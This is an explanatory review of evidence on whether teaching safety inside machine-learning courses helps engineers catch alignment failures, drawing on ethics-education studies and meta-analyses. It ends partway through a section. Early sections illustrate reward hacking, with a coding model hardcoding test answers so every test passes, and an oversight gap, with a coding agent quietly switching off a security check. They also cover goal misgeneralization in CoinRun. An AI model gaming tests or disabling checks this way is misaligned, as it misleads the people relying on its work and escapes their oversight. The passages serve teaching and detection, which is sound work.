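# Does teaching safety throughout machine-learning courses help engineers catch alignment failures?

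## What would embedded safety teaching have to change?

Machine-learning engineers build programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Their education is mostly technical, covering mathematics, algorithms, and how to train models and measure their performance. A university or employer that also wants them to learn ethics or safety can teach it in a separate course or within the technical ones. Since the mid-2010s, many computer-science departments have moved towards the second approach. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, attributes this shift partly to well-publicized failures of algorithms in use, and partly to a growing recognition that what students learned in separate ethics courses did not reliably carry over to their technical work.

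An alignment failure is a case in which an AI system pursues or produces something its developers did not intend. No study appears to have tested whether engineers catch more of these failures when safety is taught throughout their machine-learning courses, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring subjects. That evidence is easy to misread, because a course can change a student's opinions, confidence and exam marks without changing how many failures that student later catches.

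### Standalone courses, embedded teaching and mixtures

A standalone course is a course or seminar wholly about ethics or safety. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes one for AI students that covers fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency, and also emphasizes reproducibility. Companies' equivalent is the yearly ethics module for staff. Pappas and Berne (2026) remark in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development* that such modules coexist with systemic harm in industry.

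Embedded teaching, also called integrated teaching, puts ethics or safety inside technical courses as modules, assignments or recurring practice. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known programme, Harvard's, after a three-semester pilot. In the introductory machine-learning course, a philosopher presented theories of wrongful discrimination and took the class through the case of an employer whose hiring outcomes correlated with applicants' race. The students then had to design a fairer hiring algorithm and defend their choices. A company can embed teaching in its work by having a product team play Judgment Call, a tabletop game, about its own product. Players list the people a technology would affect, write reviews of it from those people's perspectives, identify recurring problems and propose solutions. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues,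 2026) adapts the game for students.

Safety teaching can combine separate courses with embedded material. Many of the experts in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) wanted ethics taught within technical courses, and the paper suggests a foundational ethics sequence as well as ethics in every AI course. A company could pair a safety seminar for new staff with a standing safety question in each design review. "Embedded" can mean anything from a single class session in one course to practice across a whole curriculum, so a result from a single session is weak evidence about a whole curriculum.

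Ethics teaching is not universal in computing. Dougherty cites one survey in which 33% of 250 computing programmes required a standalone ethics course, and another in which 55% of 100 US programmes required ethics in some form. The first survey did not count embedded teaching, so the difference between the two figures is not the share of programmes that embed ethics. Dougherty also cites a finding that only 12% of technical machine-learning courses had any ethics content.

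In two earlier elective courses, the Harvard teachers kept seeing students who sincerely wanted to reason about ethics lose sight of it once they were absorbed in a technical design task. The argument for embedding rests on this observation, which is plausible but was never measured. If it is right, students need to practise noticing ethical problems during technical work, since that is when they will have to do it. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) objects that embedded teaching ties ethics to particular contexts and lacks the overarching frameworks that would help in new ones. The objection has some merit for alignment failures, because the next system may well fail in a way that no assignment covered.

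The content would also have to change. The Harvard pilot's modules covered subjects such as privacy, censorship and discrimination. Even an excellent module on discrimination may not make an engineer better at noticing that a test score is misleading.

### Three failures an engineer could meet

Reward hacking means a model scores well on the measure it is trained or tested on without doing the intended task. Suppose an engineer asks a coding model for a function that converts dates from one format to another and supplies five tests. The model writes code that checks for those five dates and returns the five expected answers. Every test passes, but the function fails on any other date. The grading rubric for coding tasks in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) classifies this kind of hardcoding as a reward hack, along with any other way of passing the tests without solving the task.

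Some special cases in code are legitimate. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes between code that returns answers copied from the test cases and code that handles small inputs separately as part of a real algorithm. A factorial function, for example, should return 1 when the input is 0. The two kinds of code can look similar and they give the same test results, so the engineer has to read the code and know what the algorithm needs.

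Misgeneralization means that a model behaves as intended on its training cases but has learned a different rule or goal, which shows in new conditions. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

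Langosco and colleagues call the reward the designers had in mind the intended objective, *R*, and the one the agent seems to pursue the behavioural objective, *R′*. Here *R* was "get the coin" and *R′* was "go right". The two coincided perfectly on the training levels, so nobody could have distinguished them using scores from those levels. The formal definition requires low reward in the new setting and behaviour that looks goal-directed, which excludes an agent that merely blunders into the obstacles. If τ is the agent's path through a level, then on average *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), meaning that the path is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a device with no goal.

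Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. Noticing the fault is harder. The agent in a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), collected the coin in 59% of levels, which an engineer might take for clumsy coin-seeking, but a baseline that cycled at random through rightward moves collected it in 55.5%. The agent's own uncertainty would not have given much warning either. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) tried methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when it should ask for help, and these prompted a request only after mistakes had happened. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all.

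An oversight gap is a part of a system's behaviour or development that nobody checks, or that existing checks cannot reveal. For example, a company might let a coding agent run commands on a server. A log records every change to the code and a reviewer reads each one, but nobody records changes to the server's settings. If the agent switches off a slow security check to finish a job, the code will still look fine to the reviewer and no alert will go out.

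Less has been written about oversight gaps than about the other two terms. The most similar concept is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when people cannot check everything it does. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists that problem, alongside reward hacking and robustness to changed conditions, as part of the agenda set by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An oversight gap can be much simpler, such as a missing log. It can also hide one of the other failures. For example, a team that never tests CoinRun with the coin moved has an oversight gap and does not know that its agent misgeneralizes.

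### From noticing to acting

To fix the flaw in the engineer's date function, someone has to notice that the code contains the test answers, understand how that happened and what it affects, judge whether it matters enough to delay a release, and report it to whoever can decide. Someone then has to write better tests or retrain the model, and check that the change worked.

These steps adapt two frameworks from research on professional ethics. The psychologist James Rest proposed in the 1980s that moral behaviour has four components. *The Nexus of Emotional Intelligence, Empathy, and Moral Sensitivity*, a study of nursing, defines moral sensitivity as recognizing an ethical issue, moral judgment as determining the right course of action, moral motivation as putting ethical values ahead of personal interests, and moral character as the perseverance to follow through.

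*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) looks more closely at the early part of that process. Ethical sensitivity is the tendency to notice and make sense of a morally relevant feature of one's work without being told it is there. Boyd and Katie Shilton reviewed 108 studies of ethical sensitivity in professions from medicine to accounting. They divided it into recognition, which is noticing the feature; particularization, which is coming to understand the situation by reflecting and seeking information; and judgment, which is deciding what to do. Boyd then used this framework in an experiment with machine-learning engineers.

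Recognition corresponds to noticing and particularization to understanding, while Rest's moral sensitivity includes some of both. Reporting and acting draw on Rest's motivation and character. They are separate steps here because the engineer who finds a flaw often has no power to stop a release. Rest and colleagues also warned that the components do not follow a fixed order. For example, an engineer whose last report led to a repair may well start looking harder for flaws.

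Skill at one step toward moral action is a poor guide to skill at the next. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) reports a test in which dental students had to identify the ethical issues in a professional encounter. Their scores correlated with a standard test of moral judgment at 0.51 among first-year students, but at only 0.24 among third-years, which was not statistically significant. Across studies, moral judgment accounts for about 10–15% of the differences in people's moral behaviour. Pappas and Berne conclude that engineering curricula have done far more for awareness and judgment than for intention and action. They add that people at work often stay silent because they have weighed how speaking up could hurt them.

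For alignment failures, the steps also differ in how much of each is moral and how much is technical. Jordan opens with a recall coordinator at Ford who reviewed photographs of a burnt-out Pinto, a car whose petrol tank ruptured in rear-end collisions, and voted against a recall. The coordinator had the technical facts and later described how concern for human life had faded in the job. With CoinRun, the engineers may care a great deal, but they need to know that coins and right-hand walls were correlated in the training levels. Boyd describes recognition as a shift from seeing a task as technical to seeing it as ethical. To catch an alignment failure, engineers need to make an earlier shift, within the technical work, from "the score is good" to "the score may not mean what I think it means". Engineers who have never heard of a proxy goal will not make that shift through conscience alone.

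Understanding the failure is mostly technical too (moving the coin, writing fresh tests), although asking who might be hurt is a moral question. Judgment takes both kinds of skill. Reporting is largely moral and social. Acting takes technical skill to make the repair, and sometimes courage to insist on a delay. Ethics teaching could therefore improve reporting without improving noticing, and a good course on testing models could do the reverse. Suppose a group of engineers notices 20 flaws out of 100 and reports 15. Teaching that persuaded them to report everything they noticed would raise the number reported to 20, but the other 80 flaws would stay in the system.

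This is probably the best reason to expect embedded *safety* teaching in particular to help, since it could address the technical and moral steps together. Jordan's dental example offers modest support. Third-year students scored higher on ethical sensitivity than first-years, which suggests that knowing the field helps people see its ethical problems. The comparison cannot show which part of their dental education made the difference.

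### What a study can measure

Evaluators of workplace courses often use Donald Kirkpatrick's model, which has four levels: participants' reactions, what they learned, how they behave afterwards, and the results for the organization. Most evaluations focus on the first two levels. Of the health-education studies that *Applications of the Kirkpatrick Model in Post-secondary Health Sciences Education* reviewed, 88% measured reactions, mostly with surveys, and 85% measured learning. But *Enhancing Care Transitions for Older People through Interprofessional Simulation* points out that participants can be satisfied and meet the learning objectives without changing what they do.

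A finer ranking suits alignment failures better. It runs from the outcome furthest from catching a real failure to the nearest.

| Outcome | What it could look like for reward hacking | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Students rate a session on reward hacking | Whether they learned anything |
| Confidence | Students say they could spot hardcoded answers | Whether they could |
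| Test score | Students define reward hacking and identify examples in an exam | Whether they would look for it unprompted |
| Choice in a written scenario | Students read about an engineer who finds hardcoded answers before a launch, and say what they would do | Whether they would have found the answers, or spoken up with a real job at stake |
| Performance on a seeded fault | Students review code in which researchers have planted a flaw on purpose, so as to count who finds it | Whether the habit lasts outside the exercise |
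| Conduct at work | Records show which failures engineers found, reported and repaired | Whether the course was the cause |

The order reflects closeness to the goal, not the quality of a study. A careful experiment with written scenarios can give better evidence about cause and effect than a loosely designed survey of workplaces.

Boyd found that studies of recognition mostly gave people a written scenario and counted the moral problems they named. Asking people to name the problems reveals that there are some, which is a serious weakness here. A "funnel" interview addresses this by starting with indirect questions and becoming more pointed, so that people can raise an issue before anyone prompts them. According to Jordan, when researchers asked television viewers about a news report in a way designed not to lead them, the viewers noticed on average fewer than four of its 11 ethical issues.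 A seeded fault can have the same weakness as a written scenario if the instructions tell students to look for one.

In their own study, Pappas and Berne taught 84 engineering students in a required ethics course and found gains in students' confidence about speaking up, how useful they thought the material was, their intentions and their responses to scenarios. They call these "proximal indicators" and say they did not test transfer, which is the use of something learned in one setting in another, such as a job.

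Studies often report such gains as an effect size, *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). If students who took a course average 70 points, students who did not average 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Effective strategies for research integrity training* pooled 75 effect sizes from 30 studies of courses on responsible research and concluded that different learning outcomes need separate analysis, so a large *d* for knowledge does not show that conduct improved.

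## Do students learn more ethics from a separate course or inside technical courses?

Neither format has a proven advantage. Studies that compared both with a control group did not find either clearly better. Analyses that pooled many evaluations favored standalone courses, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of this evidence also concerns how well students reason about an ethical problem that someone has already pointed out to them, whereas an engineer has to notice the problem first.

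### The argument for embedding

Grosz and colleagues designed Harvard's programme to make thinking about ethics a habit, so that students would stop forgetting about it in the middle of a design task. Each course spends only one or two class meetings and an assignment on ethics, but students get more modules as they take more courses, each tied to the technical material they are learning at the time. The team expects modules across the whole curriculum to have "a compounding effect", and does not expect a single module to produce ethically minded designers. A study of one module in one course cannot test that compounding effect.

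Teaching ethics inside technical courses may also affect whether students see it as part of engineering. *A Systematic Approach to Engineering Ethics Education* (Li and Fu, 2010) reviews the arguments for the main formats. One recurring worry is that students will conclude ethics is not really part of engineering if a professor from another department teaches it. They get the opposite message when their own engineering professors teach and grade it.

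By 2021, Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands had run standalone ethics courses for more than 20 years. Over the last five, it had also started building "ethics learning lines" into its bachelor's programmes. *Ethics for Comprehensive Engineers* (2021), published by the European Society for Engineering Education (SEFI), says a main reason was that ethics is inherent to engineering and should not look like an isolated extra. This is a claim about what engineering is, and someone could accept it even if students learned no more from the new format than from the old one.

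### The argument for a separate course

A separate semester-long course gives a teacher time to explain a theory, apply it to a case, show where it fails and come back to it a month later, which is too much for one or two class meetings. It also makes it easy to control what students cover, which Li and Fu count among its main advantages. In the embedded programmes they reviewed, professors typically volunteered for a workshop and then used the material in their own classes. Li and Fu found no mention of professors coordinating with one another, and they doubted that "a collective of random activities" would achieve much.

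Teaching safety inside technical courses could easily leave gaps. Suppose a department has four machine-learning courses, and each lecturer adds a session on ethics. All four choose biased hiring data, which is a sensible choice because it is a well-known example with good readings. Students then graduate having covered that problem four times without ever hearing about misgeneralization.

The remaining argument is about expertise. A specialist in ethics usually teaches the separate course, while embedded teaching often depends on engineers who have never studied the subject. *Engineering Ethics Curriculum Development from an Engineering Philosophy Perspective* (He, 2026) describes a severe shortage in Chinese universities of teachers who know both ethics and engineering practice. Harvard avoided this problem by sending philosophers into computer-science classes, which takes money and people.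 A philosopher who prepares and teaches three or four modules in a term works on them for 14 to 20 hours a week.

The expertise argument for a separate course is weaker for alignment failures, because students mostly need technical knowledge to notice reward hacking. The best teacher may be someone who has spent weeks finding out why a model's score was too good, and that person is more likely to work in the machine-learning group than in the philosophy department. Still, an ordinary machine-learning lecturer may know little about misgeneralization, and a department with only one person who understands it might reasonably give that person a separate course.

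Some universities have tried to get the benefits of both approaches. In team teaching, an engineer and a philosopher teach an ethics course together, which works as long as a willing and qualified engineer is available. The University of Michigan compiled a library of podcast lectures from 53 volunteer faculty members across campus. To complete the ethics course, students worked through a required number of modules and attended small discussion groups.

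Li and Fu conclude that embedding is "likely superior", provided that somebody manages it. They propose that a panel of ethicists, professors, practising engineers and students decide what to teach by answering rounds of anonymous questionnaires until they broadly agree. Engineering faculty and specialists in course design would then decide where each topic goes. This would deal with the four-lecturers problem. But Li and Fu based their conclusion on published arguments and did not compare what students learned.

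### The Georgia Tech comparison

Drake, Griffin and colleagues (2005), in *Engineering Ethical Curricula*, compared the two formats at their university, Georgia Tech, which already used both. About half of its engineering schools required a semester-long course related to ethics, and the others put ethics modules into required engineering courses.

The study followed three groups of students, according to the researchers' 2006 summary of *Engineering Ethical Curricula*. One group of 129 took a full-semester course in ethics for technical professions, taught by someone with a doctorate in philosophy. Another 109 took an industrial-engineering course on modelling that included two lectures on ethics, two short cases in class and a third case as a group lab assignment. The control group was 26 students in a probability course with no ethics content. Everyone took the Defining Issues Test at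 the beginning and the end.

The Defining Issues Test is the most common measure in this literature. It grew out of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, and James Rest, whose four components of moral behaviour came up earlier, developed it with colleagues. Students read a dilemma, choose what to do, rate a list of considerations by importance and rank the top four. Each consideration reflects one of three kinds of reasoning:

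- preconventional reasoning, from self-interest
- conventional reasoning, from laws and social norms
- postconventional reasoning, from universal principles such as justice

Suppose the dilemma is about an engineer who learns that a supplier has faked a safety certificate. The considerations might include whether the engineer would lose a bonus, whether company rules require a report, and whether the people who will use the product have a right to know that it could hurt them. A student who ranks principled considerations, such as the users' right to know, near the top gets a higher P score, which runs from 0 to 95. A related score, the N2, is higher if the student also rejects self-interested considerations, such as the bonus.

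The full course had an effect size of less than 0.2 on both scores. Students who took the module did slightly worse at the end than at the beginning. Neither group improved significantly more than the controls, and according to the 2006 summary, any gains came mainly from students having seen the test before.

That result is disappointing for both formats, but the control group was very small. With 129 students in one group and 26 in the other, the standard error of the difference is about √(1/129 + 1/26) ≈ 0.21 standard deviations of students' changes in score. The course would have had to beat the control by about twice that, or 0.42, to reach statistical significance, so the study would probably have missed a real benefit of 0.2 or 0.3. It gives good reason to doubt that either format had a large effect on moral reasoning, but much less reason to think that the effect was zero.

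The students also were not assigned to groups at random. Those in schools that required an ethics course chose one from a list, while the modelling and probability courses had mostly second-year students. Scores varied with level of education, so some of the differences between groups may not have come from the teaching.

### Two opposite readings of one study

People have since used this study to support both formats. In *Exploring the relations between ethical reasoning and moral intuitions*, Clancy and Zhu cite it and a meta-analysis for the initial conclusion that standalone engineering ethics courses are more effective than integrated modules. But the abstract of the study's journal version, *Engineering ethical curricula* (2005), recommends that engineering ethics be "integrative, delivered at multiple points in the curriculum", with examples from the students' own discipline.

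Both readings start from a finding of the study. Students in the full course improved more than students who had the module, so a reader comparing only those two formats will pick the course. But the course did not do significantly better than no ethics teaching at all. Drake and colleagues asked whether the usual ways of teaching ethics were good enough and concluded that they were not. If a semester-long course and a module of a few hours both fail, it is natural to suggest spreading the teaching out and making it more specific.

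The data don't give much support to either reading. Doing better than the module group means little, because that group's scores went down. Nobody in the study received ethics teaching at multiple points in the curriculum, so the recommendation to teach it that way is a hypothesis that the study prompted but did not test. It may well be right, but the paper isn't evidence that integration works, and the embedded teaching it did test had the worst results.

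### What the Defining Issues Test leaves out

A more basic problem with relying on this test is that it gives students the dilemma and the relevant considerations, so they only have to rank the considerations. An engineer could get an excellent P score and still never open the file in which a coding model has hardcoded its answers. The 2006 summary acknowledges that the test covers only one component of moral conduct, and that recognizing when a situation calls for ethical judgment is just as important. It adds that a general test may miss the kind of judgment a particular profession needs.

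The scoring is also slightly unsuited to safety work. An engineer who reports a suspicious test result only because the team's rules require it is using conventional reasoning, which earns no credit towards the P score, but the result still gets reported. Conversely, Clancy and Zhu note that researchers have consistently failed to find that professional ethicists behave more ethically than other people, though they presumably reason about ethics better than most.

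Three of the four Georgia Tech researchers later developed more specific tests with their colleague Jason Borenstein. Borenstein, Drake and colleagues (2008) set out to measure awareness of ethical issues, which is much closer to noticing problems, in *The Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering (TESSE)*. Borenstein, Drake and colleagues (2010) kept the general approach of the Defining Issues Test but used technical dilemmas in *The Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)*. The engineering version has six dilemmas, each with 12 considerations.

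Clancy and Zhu gave the engineering version of the test to students at a joint American and Chinese institute in Shanghai, before and after a required standalone course. The course began with cases from around the world and worked up to principles, whereas most courses begin with principles or professional codes. Among the 99 students with usable answers from both occasions, scores for ethical reasoning rose significantly. This is mildly encouraging for separate courses, but the study had no control group, and taking the test twice can raise scores, as the Georgia Tech researchers suspected. The 99 were also fewer than half of those who took part, since more than 200 students completed the survey each time.

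A flat result on the Defining Issues Test, which is a general test, should not count for much. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, by Katsarov and colleagues, reports no significant gain on it in any included study, even where students made large gains on other measures. Other evaluations did find that engineering students' scores rose after a course on ethical and social issues, and even after a single case study followed by a class discussion.

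### Confidence and courage

A later quasi-experiment used the same three-way design, with a control group, embedded modules and standalone courses, but measured a wider range of outcomes. Neither format improved students' moral judgment or their knowledge of responsible research practice, but both raised perspective-taking (seeing a situation from other people's point of view), moral efficacy (confidence in handling ethical problems) and moral courage (readiness to act on one's judgment under pressure). Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the standalone courses did no better than the embedded modules on these measures.

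This fits the Georgia Tech result on moral judgment and adds a more hopeful finding. If the gains last, they could make engineers more willing to report the flaws they find, though probably no better at finding them.

### Pooling the evaluations

A study of a hundred or so students cannot reliably detect small differences, so researchers use meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes from many studies. Antes and colleagues (2009) pooled 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences and found larger effects for separate courses than for embedded ones. Watts and colleagues (2017) pooled 66 studies and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.51 for separate courses and 0.44 for embedded teaching. Katsarov and colleagues cite both meta-analyses and suggest that a separate course probably has more room to cover a range of topics.

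The difference of 0.07 between 0.51 and 0.44 is weak evidence that separate courses work better. Katsarov and colleagues ran a similar analysis on 75 effect sizes, and their overall average had a standard error of 0.05. If the average for each format in the 2017 analysis were equally precise, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. The observed difference would then be about one standard error, and statistical significance usually requires about two. The plausible range for the true difference would run from 0.07 in favour of embedding to 0.21 in favour of separate courses. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Watts and colleagues had to divide their studies between the two formats.

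The 2017 analysis found much bigger differences when it divided the studies in other ways.

| What Watts and colleagues compared | Higher average *d* | Lower average *d* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Standalone, 0.51 | Embedded, 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Length of teaching | Under 8 hours, 0.61 | 16 hours or more, 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Attendance | Voluntary, 0.52 | Mandatory, 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Publication | Published, 0.59 | Unpublished, 0.25 | 0.34 |
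| Type of test | Specific to the field, 0.70 | General, 0.29 | 0.41 |

The type of test made almost six times as much difference as the course format. Matching the test closely to the course would therefore make the course look more effective than changing its place in the curriculum would. Field-specific tests aren't necessarily misleading, since a general test like the Defining Issues Test may miss real learning. But a test written to match the course may measure little beyond recall of recent lessons.

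These other differences could also create an apparent gap between formats where none exists, most obviously through who attends. Students often choose a standalone elective because the subject interests them, whereas a module inside a required machine-learning course also reaches students who would never sign up for ethics. If the standalone courses in the sample had more volunteers, some of their advantage would come from who enrolled rather than from the format. For safety, the students who would not volunteer are arguably the ones a department most needs to reach, so a slightly smaller average effect on everyone might be worth more than a larger one on a few interested students.

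Differences in what the studies measured could have the same effect. In the 2017 analysis, knowledge improved more than moral judgment, with an average *d* of 0.78 against 0.25. Suppose the two formats work equally well, but half of the results for standalone courses come from knowledge tests and half from tests of judgment. The standalone average would then be about 0.51. If only 37% of the results for embedded teaching came from knowledge tests and the rest from tests of judgment, the embedded average would be about 0.45. So a modest difference in what researchers chose to measure could produce nearly the whole gap.

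Katsarov and colleagues raise this problem to explain the surprising result that teaching for under eight hours seemed to work better than teaching for 16 hours or more. They suggest that many of the short courses may have tested knowledge, while longer ones tried to improve judgment, which is harder. The same problem applies equally to the comparison of formats, although they do not make that connection.

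Katsarov and colleagues' results differ from the 2017 ones in two ways. Peer-reviewed studies averaged 0.55 and unpublished ones 0.50, which is not a meaningful difference. Courses of more than five hours did better than shorter ones when all outcomes were combined, although length made no clear difference to knowledge or judgment separately. Katsarov and colleagues included only teaching about responsible research, and just 13 of the 66 studies in the earlier analysis met their criteria. The two reviews therefore rest on largely different evidence, even though their subjects sound the same, which is another reason not to base a curriculum on a gap of 0.07.

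### How students practise may matter more

Katsarov and colleagues examined what students did in class and found a difference large enough to take seriously. They did not test separate courses against embedded ones.

They sorted courses into three types. In theoretical courses, students did not work on practical ethical problems. In deliberative courses, students discussed concrete problems, but mainly as an intellectual exercise. In practical courses, students worked on concrete problems in a way that also involved their emotions and the pressures of the situation. For example, a deliberative class might debate whether a researcher was wrong to leave out inconvenient data. In a practical class, a student might play a junior researcher whose supervisor wants the data removed by Friday, and have to decide what to say.

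Practical courses improved moral judgment by an average of 0.63, based on 11 effect sizes. Deliberative courses improved it by 0.13, based on 12 effect sizes, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The gap of 0.50 is about seven times the gap between formats in the 2017 analysis. Practical courses also improved knowledge more, by 1.01 against 0.48, which the researchers had not expected. These results conflict with the view of many research ethics teachers that discussing cases is the best method.

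The comparison is between different courses with different students and tests, so practical courses may have had other advantages, such as keener teachers. The researchers could not check this, because few studies described the teachers' experience. They also tried hundreds of statistical models to find the ones that best explained the results, which can make a pattern look neater than it is. However, the advantage of practical courses remained when they left out various individual studies.

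Two of their other results bear on the argument for embedding. Supporters of embedding say that students learn ethics better when it is specific to their field, but courses for a single discipline did no better than courses for mixed groups. Supporters also emphasize repetition, but courses that covered more cases were no more effective than courses that covered fewer. Neither result refutes the Harvard approach. Working through eight cases in one course, perhaps hurriedly, is different from meeting one case in each of eight courses over three years. But these results don't support the case for habituation either, so it needs separate evidence.

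The review has the least to offer about ethical sensitivity, the outcome closest to catching alignment failures. Katsarov and colleagues found 13 effect sizes for it, averaging 0.42, so teaching can apparently make students moderately better at noticing ethical issues, at least on tests. But the results varied too little between studies for the researchers to analyse why some courses improved ethical sensitivity more than others.

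More recent work has not answered the question. He lists standalone courses, integration into technical courses and modular teaching as the main international models, and studies ethics teaching in China through policy documents, course materials and interviews. These methods can show where a programme has problems, but not which model teaches students more.

The choice of exercise therefore looks at least as important as the choice of format when a department plans to teach about alignment failures. Students could discuss in the abstract whether an engineer should report a model that games its tests, or a student could find hardcoded test answers in their own project the night before a demonstration and have to decide what to tell the rest of the team. A lecturer could set the second exercise in a safety seminar or in an ordinary machine-learning assignment.

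## What have ethics modules in computing courses changed?

Short ethics modules usually leave computing students more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with ethical issues. Few researchers have tested whether the modules help students spot a problem nobody has pointed out, and their results are mixed.

### Inside a machine-learning module

Northeastern University has run ethics modules in its computing courses since 2019. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, by Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, describes one from an undergraduate course on data mining and machine learning. It consisted of two 100-minute class sessions and a group assignment. Because students were learning to build and evaluate predictive models, the module dealt with what makes a model fair and when people should reject even a "perfectly" predictive one.

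The instructor began with real failures, including an Amazon hiring algorithm that was biased against women. Small groups then tried to work out what makes treatment fair and what makes an outcome fair. This introduced the difference between procedural accounts, in which fairness depends on how people reach a decision, and patterned accounts, in which it depends on who ends up with what. Next, the groups played Survival of the Best Fit, a web game about designing a fair hiring procedure, and the class discussed whether any group had satisfied both accounts. A lecture then covered sources of unfairness, such as how a team collects data, and ways to reduce it.

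In the second session, students learned to do a values analysis. They identified the people a technology affects directly and indirectly, worked out which values were at stake, and looked for conflicts between those values. The class practised on the hiring game and on an imaginary university admissions algorithm. For the assignment, groups wrote an analysis of the admissions algorithm, and computer-science teaching assistants graded it using the instructor's rubric. Lectures took up about half of the two sessions, and group tasks and discussion took up the rest.

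The format would suit safety teaching. A safety version could give each group a model with a suspiciously high score and have them find out why it scored so high, instead of asking whether anyone should use an accurate model.

### Satisfaction and attitudes

Harvard surveyed its students after each session of the pilot, which covered 14 courses. Grosz and colleagues report that more than 80% of students in every course found the sessions interesting. In all but two classes, more than 80% also wanted to learn more about ethics in future computer-science courses. These answers measure only satisfaction, but they are encouraging because students often find required ethics courses annoying or irrelevant. Nobody surveyed the students beforehand, so the results cannot show that their interest increased. One student also commented that two classes had overlapped, a mild case of the repetition that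 results when several lecturers choose the same example, such as biased hiring data.

Northeastern's evaluation was more careful. Kopec and colleagues registered their hypotheses, then surveyed students before and after modules in five courses in autumn 2021. Of 416 students, 189 gave usable answers both times, rating their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

| Statement, paraphrased | Before | After | Change |
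|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Any design choice that the law permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need to work with experts from other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
| Before enrolling here, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

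Agreement with the third statement fell, as the teachers wanted. The last statement was a check, since no module can change how sure someone was before university. Agreement with it rose anyway, by as much as agreement with the statement about moral implications. When Kopec and colleagues took this into account, only the changes in the first and third statements remained statistically significant. The largest change was only a third of a point, and there was no control group. However, at least half the students had already given the most desirable answer possible to the second, third and fourth statements before the module, which left little room for improvement.

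Students also gave an average rating of 4.13 to the statement that the module had improved their ability to notice ethical implications of the course material. They gave only 2.58 to the statement that it had improved their programming, so they were probably not just being polite. The first rating is encouraging, but it measures only students' confidence in their ability to notice such implications.

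The Harvard team considers it crucial for computer-science professors to participate fully in designing the modules and to join the class sessions. At Northeastern, professors were often much less involved, and the programme took up the equivalent of one course in its permanent staff's teaching load. The evaluation's results suggest that a university without Harvard's resources can still change some attitudes. Professors' involvement may still matter, though, because nobody compared modules with and without it.

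### Spacing matters more than quantity, at least for confidence

The University of Toronto's Embedded Ethics Education Initiative has produced the most useful evidence on repetition. Its *Publications and Presentations* page has abstracts of three studies that Diane Horton and colleagues published between 2022 and 2024.

The 2022 study tested two modules in an early programming course. They covered contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, which involves a trade-off between privacy and public health. Students had to argue for a viewpoint their teachers assigned, such as that of a health professional or of someone who cared above all about privacy. They also completed a short writing task worth 1% of the course grade.

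*Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses: Does it Work?'*, a reader's summary, describes a comparison of 217 students who had the modules with 624 in a different programming course that had none. Students answered six questions about their interest in ethics and their confidence in handling ethical issues, for a score of up to 42. The average rose from 28.1 to 32.4 with the modules, and from 27.9 to 28.2 without them. The final gap of about 4.2 points is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, a medium effect.

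The researchers did not assign students to courses at random, and the groups differed in some ways, such as the share of women (24% in the group with modules and 38% in the group without them). But the groups started with almost the same scores, so the modules probably caused much of the gain.

Horton and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of taking more modules. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the findings. The first module again had a benefit, but students who took several modules in one semester did not report more confidence than those who took one. Scores fell between semesters, but a new module in a later semester brought them back to their original level. Horton and colleagues conclude that a modest number of modules spaced over a degree may be enough.

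The benefit of teaching safety throughout a degree may therefore depend more on how the modules are spaced than on how many there are. On this evidence, a department that has room for four modules should teach one in each of four semesters instead of all four in one. The findings are also evidence against the compounding effect that the Harvard team expects, because scores only returned to their earlier level with each new module instead of rising above it.

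Extra practice could improve skill without raising confidence, though. A student who has worked through three kinds of reward hack might find a fourth faster but feel no more confident than after the first. The Toronto questionnaire would not detect that improvement, which is what matters for catching failures.

In 2024, the Toronto researchers studied whether ethics modules had helped students recognize and deal with ethical issues during later work experience in industry or research. The results suggested that modules can help, although the researchers want further studies. The evidence concerns real workplaces but comes from students' own reports, which are weaker than a record of what they caught because students can't report problems they failed to notice.

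### Confidence and faith in technology

Most programmes write their own questionnaires, so their results are hard to compare. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, tested one that all programmes could use. They surveyed 474 people in the United States with a computer-science education, and then another 464. More than half were undergraduates.

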